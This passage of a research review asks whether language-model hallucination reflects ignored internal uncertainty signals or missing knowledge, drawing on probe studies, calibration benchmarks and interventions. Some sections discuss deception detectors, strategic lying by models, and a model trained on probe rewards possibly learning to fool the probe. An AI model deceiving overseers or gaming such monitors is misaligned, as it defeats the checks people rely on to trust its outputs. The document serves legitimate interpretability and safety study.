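When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model isn't necessarily lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of factual questions. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether Sting is a police officer, perhaps because the singer's band was called The Police. A probe gave that answer only a 10% chance of being correct.

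Liu and colleagues used the word "deception" for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, without claiming that the models intended anything. Such cases were common in only one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. More often, either the probe or the output was uncertain. For example, the output might be confident while the probe was close to 50%, and the probe would be more accurate on average because it was better calibrated. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the output on others. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which would be strange if the hidden states contained the truth and the output concealed it.

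A confident answer paired with an inconclusive probe result still supports the view that hallucination is a control failure, because it fits the case where a model has an internal signal of uncertainty that doesn't affect its answer. This case doesn't involve a true answer that the model represents internally but doesn't give.

Liu and colleagues also checked how much the probe gained from seeing labeled examples. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers and then asked it the questions directly. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on one dataset and 4.0 on another, and lost by 1.7 on the third. The probe's lead over the original model therefore doesn't show that the model was unable to express the information in its answers. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the improvement from fine-tuning is evidence of a latent capacity, unless the training also taught the model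 new facts or patterns specific to the dataset.

Sometimes a model's output contains information that checking its answers would miss. In an experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" every time and was right only half the time. But the difference between its probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated the cases where "yes" was correct from those where "no" was, scoring 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. The model's cutoff between the two answers was in the wrong place. A version with 4 billion parameters answered correctly 92% of the time.

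Researchers can also misread a model's confidence. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a widely available program that asks a model about its answer and then measures the probability of "True" as the next word. The models were often more likely to write something else there, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The program's scores were no better than chance on one test and worse than chance on another. Rewording or repairing the measurement helped. A probe compared with such a faulty score will seem to reveal hidden knowledge even if the model has none.

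### What probes add to a careful reading of the output

Recent studies that use stronger comparisons have found much smaller advantages for probes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve on a combination of several output signals. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model, but the output signals were already nearly perfect there, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06. All four gains were statistically reliable, so the hidden states did contain a little information that the output signals lacked.

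*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the question's subject and general difficulty. The hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise. For obscure facts, they made the predictions slightly worse.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report far larger gains. They took the average difference in hidden states between right and wrong answers to 50 labeled questions and used it to choose among multiple-choice answers. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on science questions rose from 44.4% to 66.5%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy across five models rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

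But their baseline was the probability of each answer's exact words, which depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is true. They didn't compare their method with asking the model which answer was correct. The large gains are therefore poor evidence that hidden states contain much more than the output. The results do suggest, like Orgad and colleagues', that there is no single truth signal. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles, so a probe for one gave little information about another.

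### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a particular layer contains information about certain statements in a form that a dot product can extract. As Liu and colleagues caution, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Like the Othello researchers, Ruscio and Thompson changed hidden states to test whether the model uses the information in them. They found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another, then copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question, so later layers use information about the particular fact. In failures where the right answer was readable from the hidden states, removing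 the direction that carried the right token also weakened that token at the output, although the researchers say this older test needs further checking. This evidence suggests that the right answer in the hidden states influences the output, but less than a competing answer does.

A probe may also track the model's answer instead of the truth. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), the reading of a fixed probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model moved with whichever answer the model kept. Burns and colleagues' probe, by contrast, stayed accurate when misleading examples lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. A developer who wanted to detect when a model had been talked out of a correct answer would need a probe that tracks the truth, but a high score on ordinary questions doesn't show which of the two a probe tracks.

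*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why truth may be hard to find inside a model. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so the model need not represent correctness. But the model determines whether it answers or declines, so its hidden states must differ between those two cases.

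## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

Whether a model has stored an answer depends only on the model, so it might detect its own ignorance more easily than its own errors. This matters most when the model hasn't stored the true answer, as with a stranger's birthday. Inventing a date is a control failure if the model had a usable signal that it lacked the answer, and a capability deficit if it had no such signal.

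### What models report about their own knowledge

The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. In large models, these probabilities roughly matched how often the answers were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This prediction is an ignorance signal in the strict sense because it is made before the model answers. The ability to make such predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the predictions were less well calibrated there.

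OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) suggested that post-training damages this ability. A common measure of the damage is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

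A larger calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the information about which of its answers are right. In the models Moon tested, preference training made calibration worse but barely affected the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still have no basis for abstaining. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, its scores can't show which answers to withhold. Selective abstention depends on the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call discrimination in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

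Current models differ widely in both respects. In August 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* put 3,000 questions to 14 models with reasoning turned off. The questions covered invented people and works, events after the models' training data ended, obscure true facts, and values blacked out in a supplied document. After each answer, the model received a separate prompt to state how confident it was. The calibration score below is 1 minus the expected calibration error on answers the model gave without hedging.

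| Model | Answered without hedging (%) | Unhedged and wrong (%) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14 | 11 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 43 | 32 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 | 39 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72 | 63 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly three-quarters of the questions without hedging and got only about 12% of those answers right. Yet its calibration score, the second-highest of the 14 models, implies that the confidence it stated in those answers when asked averaged at most 49%. (The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.) This is what we would expect if the model had a signal of its own uncertainty but didn't use it when answering. Gemma 4 31B is closer to a capability deficit, since its score implies an average confidence of at least 65% in answers that were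 right about 9% of the time.

Most of the models tested are small or older, so these figures may not hold for the strongest ones. A program sorted the replies, and human coders who checked the results found that it exaggerated the differences between models. Half of the questions had no correct substantive answer, so the calibration scores largely reflect how much confidence a model expresses in answers that must be false.

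### Semantic entropy

Asking a model how sure it is tests both its uncertainty and its ability to describe that uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty without asking the model to describe it. They asked a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and checked whether the answers agreed.

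"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so the researchers first grouped the answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of probability in group c. If ten replies to a question about a birthday give ten different dates, the semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If all ten replies mean "Paris", it is zero, however differently they are worded. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping.

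The method can't catch an error that a model repeats. If all ten replies give the same wrong city, the entropy is zero, as it is for Paris. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used is a simpler version of this method and has the same limitation.

When a model's guesses at a question scatter, its internal computations contain a sign that it does not know the answer. Semantic entropy measures this scatter across ten replies, and the model has no access to the other nine when it writes one of them. But the scatter comes from probabilities that the model computes every time. Orgad and colleagues' probes could also identify, from hidden states, many of the questions on which a model would scatter its guesses.

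### Familiar names and the refusal circuit

The 14 models differed most on questions about invented people, places and works, where their overall scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Invented names should be the easiest unknowns for a model to detect, because they never occur in the training text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models that could detect them.

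Researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's hidden state down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. Some features were active on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could give facts about. Others were active on names it could not give facts about. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about obscure ones. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text.

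This is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the model uses the signal. A later test on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had more mixed results. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a single feature that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary probe, but adjusting that feature did not make the model better at choosing which questions to refuse.

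*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how such a signal can control a reply. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question contains a familiar name, features for known names suppress that group, and the model answers. Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person, because the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

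The circuit fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic. Probably, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although Claude could not recall any of his papers. It then produced a title that fits a prominent researcher in his field.

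In this account, the signal marks whether the model has stored much about a person, but the model needed a signal for whether it had stored one particular fact. The Karpathy error is therefore closer to a missing signal than to an ignored one. The evidence comes from a few worked examples, and Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

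### Whether models deceive when they fabricate

Scott Alexander thinks that models know when they are guessing. His evidence in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* is that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. He made the claim earlier in *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he based it on *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023).

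Zou and colleagues gave a model the same task twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. They recorded the hidden states and found the direction in which the pairs differed most. They could then use this direction to score every token of a new reply for "honesty", which they demonstrated on Vicuna-33B, an open chat model. Adding the direction to the hidden states made a model more truthful even when it was prompted to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie more. Alexander's evidence is that the honesty score falls when a model fabricates. He concluded from this in the earlier essay that hallucinating models are lying.

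In one demonstration, the score also dipped when a model truthfully reported that its grade was a D−. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. Zou and colleagues took the dip as a sign that it had come close to lying. That may be right, but the score would also have dipped if it tracked only how certain the model was, because the two probabilities were so close.

*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* tested the method more thoroughly on Mistral 7B. The detector worked on lies the model was asked to tell, but also reacted to fabrication. When asked for the ingredients of a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion", the model made some up, and the detector scored the reply as dishonest. Across 143 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, the average scores separated the two groups well, though the gap was smaller for less fanciful questions, such as who wrote a made-up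 book.

The detector also went off when nobody was being deceived, including on short stories and correct computer code. A request for a program that prints "do as i say" ten times set it off much more than the same request with "hello world", the most common example in programming. It stayed mostly quiet when the model subtracted 3 dollars from 10, but reacted more when "dollars" was replaced with "qubiots". According to the post, the detector may respond whenever the model is doing something other than retrieving facts.

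That explanation accounts for fabrication at least as well as deceit does. If it is right, the falling honesty score indicates that the model is not recalling anything. The score would then be a useful signal of ignorance and would support the weaker part of Alexander's claim, but it would not show that the model represents its answer as a deception. Other work also gives reason to distrust the labels on such features. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw et al., 2025) found that features labeled "deception" were rarely active when models lied strategically, and Anthropic notes that earlier lie detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another.

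A good test, proposed by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is whether the same features are active when the model replies, "I'm really not sure, but my best guess is..." If they are, they track low confidence. If they are active only when the model hides its doubt, Alexander's case is much stronger. The Mistral experiment didn't include this comparison, but its detector consistently fired when the model said it had no personal preferences, which is not really a deceptive statement.

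### Errors that look like recall

A signal that responds when a model recalls nothing should miss errors in which the model recalls the wrong thing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Each model completed 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

Language models pass information from one token to another through a mechanism called attention. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the answer depended heavily on what the model associates with that name, and the researchers called it an associated hallucination. "Chicago" is an example, since Obama lived there for years but was born in Honolulu. If the predictions changed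 less, they called the error unassociated, as when a model that knows nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, seems to be an associated error too. He taught there.)

The researchers then tried to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
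|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detected unassociated errors reliably and associated ones poorly. Page views (last row) measure a subject's popularity and aren't inside the model, yet they work almost as well as the hidden states. This suggests that much of the internal signal is familiarity, which may also help explain why detectors often fail on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of a leading detector's performance to spurious correlations.

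Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors (1,406 of 8,787), so most errors in this set came with a usable warning. But the set contains many obscure subjects, and people ask about famous ones more often. Among the most-viewed subjects, associated errors made up about 29% of errors.

Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when blocking attention affected them as it affects correct answers, so it isn't surprising that associated errors and correct answers look alike inside the model. They acknowledge this for attention and show that other parts of the computation also match. Still, sorting by an internal measure probably makes associated and unassociated errors look more distinct than they are. The probes' AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when their training data included both kinds.

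A further experiment comes close to applying Chen and colleagues' test for latent capacity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. When the errors were unassociated, the model then refused 82% of new questions of the same kind, compared with only 33% when they were associated. A small amount of training was enough to connect the signal for unassociated errors to the output, which makes those errors look like control failures. Associated errors had little signal to connect, so they look more like deficits in self-assessment. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

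### The cost of an imperfect signal

Yona and colleagues argue that it is hard to filter out a model's wrong answers without also discarding many correct ones. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher, which they say no current method reaches on tasks that depend on knowledge.

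Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. If it withholds enough answers to cut the wrong ones to 5, it keeps only 36 of the right ones, and about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. Few companies would sell a chatbot that withheld half of what it knew. On this view, developers reward guessing not only out of carelessness but also because they have to choose between wrong answers and withheld right ones, since the model's signal of what it knows is too weak to avoid both.

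OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made a similar trade on SimpleQA, where abstaining removed about 73% of its errors and 27% of its correct answers, according to figures from Kalai and colleagues. A signal with an AUROC of 0.8 would give roughly that result. Such a signal is far from perfect, but it can prevent most of the errors, so its weakness can't explain why a model hardly abstains.

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer and say how sure they are, instead of either answering flatly or abstaining. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for a model's words to match its intrinsic uncertainty, defined by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Abstaining would lose 60 correct answers to avoid 40 errors. Hedging keeps all 100, and the errors no longer count as hallucinations because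 the model didn't state them with confidence.

Yona and colleagues consider it feasible for a model to express its uncertainty accurately, because its words need to match only its own internal state, not the world. If its confidence in an answer is 60%, it has to convey that confidence, not determine whether the answer is true. The remaining errors are confident ones, which they call "honest mistakes" and expect only more knowledge to fix. Their proposal thus divides fabrication much as the control and deficit readings do, into uncertain answers stated flatly, which training could correct, and confident errors, which reflect something the model lacks.

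They also answer the objection that models may represent the truth and researchers just need better probes. They think better probes are worth looking for but doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact. They present an unavoidable limit as a conjecture, and their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for a present limit, since the AUROCs come from existing methods and partly from older models such as GPT-4.

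Yona and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with faithful uncertainty. A model trained to hedge may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without using its internal confidence. It would then hedge about Josh Batson, but not when it credits the better-known Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper.

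## Whether fabrication can be reduced without adding knowledge

If a model fabricates less after a developer changes its behavior without teaching it new facts, missing facts can't have been the whole cause of its earlier fabrications, and control was at least part of the problem. If fabrication falls only when the developer teaches the model new facts or gives it a search engine or database, a capability deficit is the better explanation.

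A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, so an intervention should pass this test only if it preserves correct answers. Random abstention is a useful baseline, since a model that abstains on a random 40% of questions loses about 40% of its errors and 40% of its correct answers. If an intervention removes a much larger share of the errors than of the correct answers, something in the model must distinguish the two. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA did well by this standard, removing about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors and only a seventh of its correct answers.

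### Truth steering and refusal training

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried an early intervention of this kind, called inference-time intervention. They used probes to find the parts of a model that best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted the hidden states there in the "true" direction while the model wrote. This raised the truthfulness score on TruthfulQA of Alpaca, a chat version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

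Steering doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't add facts. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and Li's team found their steering directions using questions from the same benchmark. Their result is therefore better evidence about repeating misconceptions than about fabricating details such as birthdays.

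A developer can also train a model on examples of "I don't know". Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, and it did far better than random abstention on questions about unfamiliar subjects. But it lost nearly a third of the correct answers, which few users would accept.

Joglekar and others (2025) had less success when they trained models to confess to misbehavior. The models learned to admit deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations. Citing this result, Yona and colleagues conclude that training can't make a model report errors that it doesn't represent internally. This is plausible for errors that look like recall inside the model, but less convincing for questions about unfamiliar subjects, which Llama learned to refuse from a few thousand examples.

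### Hidden states as a source of reward

Refusal training teaches a model to decline to answer, but some interventions also let it correct its answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own claims, with rewards from probes of its hidden states.

The researchers first had Gemma write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to see whether each was supported. They used Gemini's output to train two probes. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is fabricated. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on text that was not in its training data.

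When that probe flags a claim, a program asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction by reading the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely if they are also readable and on topic. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

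The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the retrained model, which fabricated less in the first place;
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that resolved a flagged claim;
- 35 points came from inserting those retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which led it to fabricate less in the rest of the answer.

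The first part is small but is the clearest evidence for the control reading. Without the program's help, the retrained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. When Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare 1,000 unlabeled pairs of answers, it chose the retrained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The reward scored Gemma's corrections but never supplied the right answer, so it probably taught the model few new facts.

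Most of the reduction depends on a program that reads the hidden states and interrupts the model. With the same program and no retraining, the original Gemma fabricated roughly 30% less. Whether this reveals a latent capacity in Chen and colleagues' sense depends on what the program's probes contribute. The probes were trained using Gemini's web searches, which is outside help. But when Gemma makes a new claim, they read only Gemma's hidden states, so most of the information about that claim must come from Gemma.

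Of the fabrications that the program caught, Gemma properly retracted 36%, replaced 22% with a correct claim and mishandled the other 42%. Its retractions succeeded more often overall, even though training had pushed it to attempt corrections more often than retractions, at a ratio of 60 to 40. Gemma therefore seems to have had a sign that something was wrong more often than it had the right answer, which fits the ignored-signal explanation better than the overridden-answer one.

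The system missed 44% of the fabrications, and about 15% of the claims it flagged were supported. Answers with inserted corrections contained 7% fewer claims. Gemini's labels were used in both training and evaluation, so any systematic mistakes in them would affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Training a model on a probe's readings could also teach it to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues used the frozen copy partly to prevent this, and the probes still ranked the retrained model's corrections well. They acknowledge that this might change with more training.

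### How often released models guess

*Honesty over Accuracy* proposes a more direct remedy, a training reward that deducts more for an error than for an abstention. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use for their largest models, but comparing successive releases can show whether a model has started to guess less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a revised version from October 2026, with 3,000 questions that models must answer without tools.

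The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread, because correct answers don't appear in the denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

In spring 2026, news reports gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a rate of 36%. The first figure is consistent with Artificial Analysis's published results for GPT-5.5, which were an accuracy of 57% and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 20. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on 37 questions in 100, which is 86% of the 43 it didn't get right. Claude's net score was 26, which fits a rate of 36% if it was right on about 46 questions in 100 and wrong on about 20. GPT-5.5 made nearly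 twice as many errors but gave about 11 more correct answers.

The rate can also rise when a model makes no new errors. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it skipped, its rate rises to 67%, even though it still makes 20 errors.

Comparing models by their answers per 100 questions is therefore clearer. The table does this with figures published by Artificial Analysis. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly right answers. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

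| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 24 | 23 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised questions) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised questions) | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

The two Gemini 3 models come closest to the test described above. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its errors that far by abstaining at random, its correct answers would have fallen from 53 to about 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro must therefore have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. It may still have withheld some correct answers and made up for them with new facts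 it had learned.

OpenAI made a similar change. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis gave Astra net scores of 43 and 44 at slightly lower effort settings, which suggests an accuracy a little above 60%. At that accuracy, errors would have fallen from nearly 40 per 100 questions for Sol to about 20 for Astra. If Astra had gained the same knowledge but guessed as often as Sol when it didn't know the answer, errors would have fallen by only about 4. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrong answers to questions the model still couldn't answer correctly.

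Anthropic's models have moved in the other direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and had a higher hallucination rate. It gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answered more often when it was uncertain. Its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its net score was 7 points better.

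These comparisons show that two models with similar gaps in their knowledge can produce very different numbers of falsehoods, and that a company can change its model's rate of fabrication from one release to the next. They don't show how the companies changed it. A developer might have trained the model to act on a signal it already had, which would support the control reading, or improved the signal itself, which would be a gain in capability.

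Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts in models, not from improving models' ability to recognize which facts they have stored. They point to SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, on which most leading models rarely refused to answer and those that refused more often gave fewer correct answers. The changes in Gemini and GPT are exceptions. However, Yona and colleagues could reply that a model can guess less without becoming better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

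The latest results still show a trade-off between giving more correct answers and giving fewer wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is a better choice than Gemini 4 Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

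Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can't be higher than about 48%. It may decline many questions it could answer correctly, or it may have less knowledge. On the earlier set of questions, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A low hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is good at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

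Researchers can find out how many correct answers a cautious model withholds by making it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The same test on Gemini 4 Carbon would show how much of its low fabrication rate comes from selective abstention and how much from general caution.

Artificial Analysis now also gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its main index, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions. A developer that trains a model to guess can therefore lose points in a prominent ranking. This is close to the grading change Kalai and colleagues called for, though the recent improvements may have other causes.

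### What remains when a model can search the web

If missing facts were the only cause of fabrication, a model that could look them up should rarely fabricate. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 difficult questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

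The researchers told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge then found the sources, read their full text where possible, and checked whether they supported the claims. It agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge counted a whole response as a hallucination if it used a software package, function or option that doesn't exist.

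The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

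Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, which supports the deficit reading. But both rates remained high, and search did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming. These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, partly because a true statement counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't support it.

Search was best at preventing invented references. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Marcus would expect this, and it also fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that models store references unreliably.

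The models had more trouble describing what their sources said. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims about research and 29.5% of Claude's went beyond the source or contradicted it. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper stresses that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

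Some of these errors still come from missing information. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 tended to find research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between them. When Hu and colleagues put all the relevant facts in the prompt, errors on TrapQA almost disappeared. But a model that has read only a summary can limit its claims to what the summary supports. If it can distinguish the details it has read from those it has supplied itself, adding unsupported details is a control failure.

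Thinking adds no facts, but it sometimes reduced hallucination more than search did. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate without search fell from 46.4% with thinking turned off to 25.7% at the highest setting. The number of claims the researchers extracted from its answers rose from 1,267 to 1,477, so the drop didn't come from making fewer claims. With search and the default amount of thinking, its rate was 35.6%. But more thinking made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's rate on these questions, and DeepSeek's thinking and non-thinking models had similar rates overall.

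In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested when models abstain by asking short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries. The models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, which makes the model more likely to guess, while an invented item usually leaves none. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy.

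GPT-5.2 abstained more when it could think first, especially on the obscure items, so it could make better use of the knowledge it already had. DeepSeek tended to abstain less when it could think first. Fan and colleagues expect obscure facts to remain difficult because new ones keep appearing. They recommend making models more aware of their uncertainty and having them check such facts by searching the web.

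## What each reading implies about danger, and for law and policy

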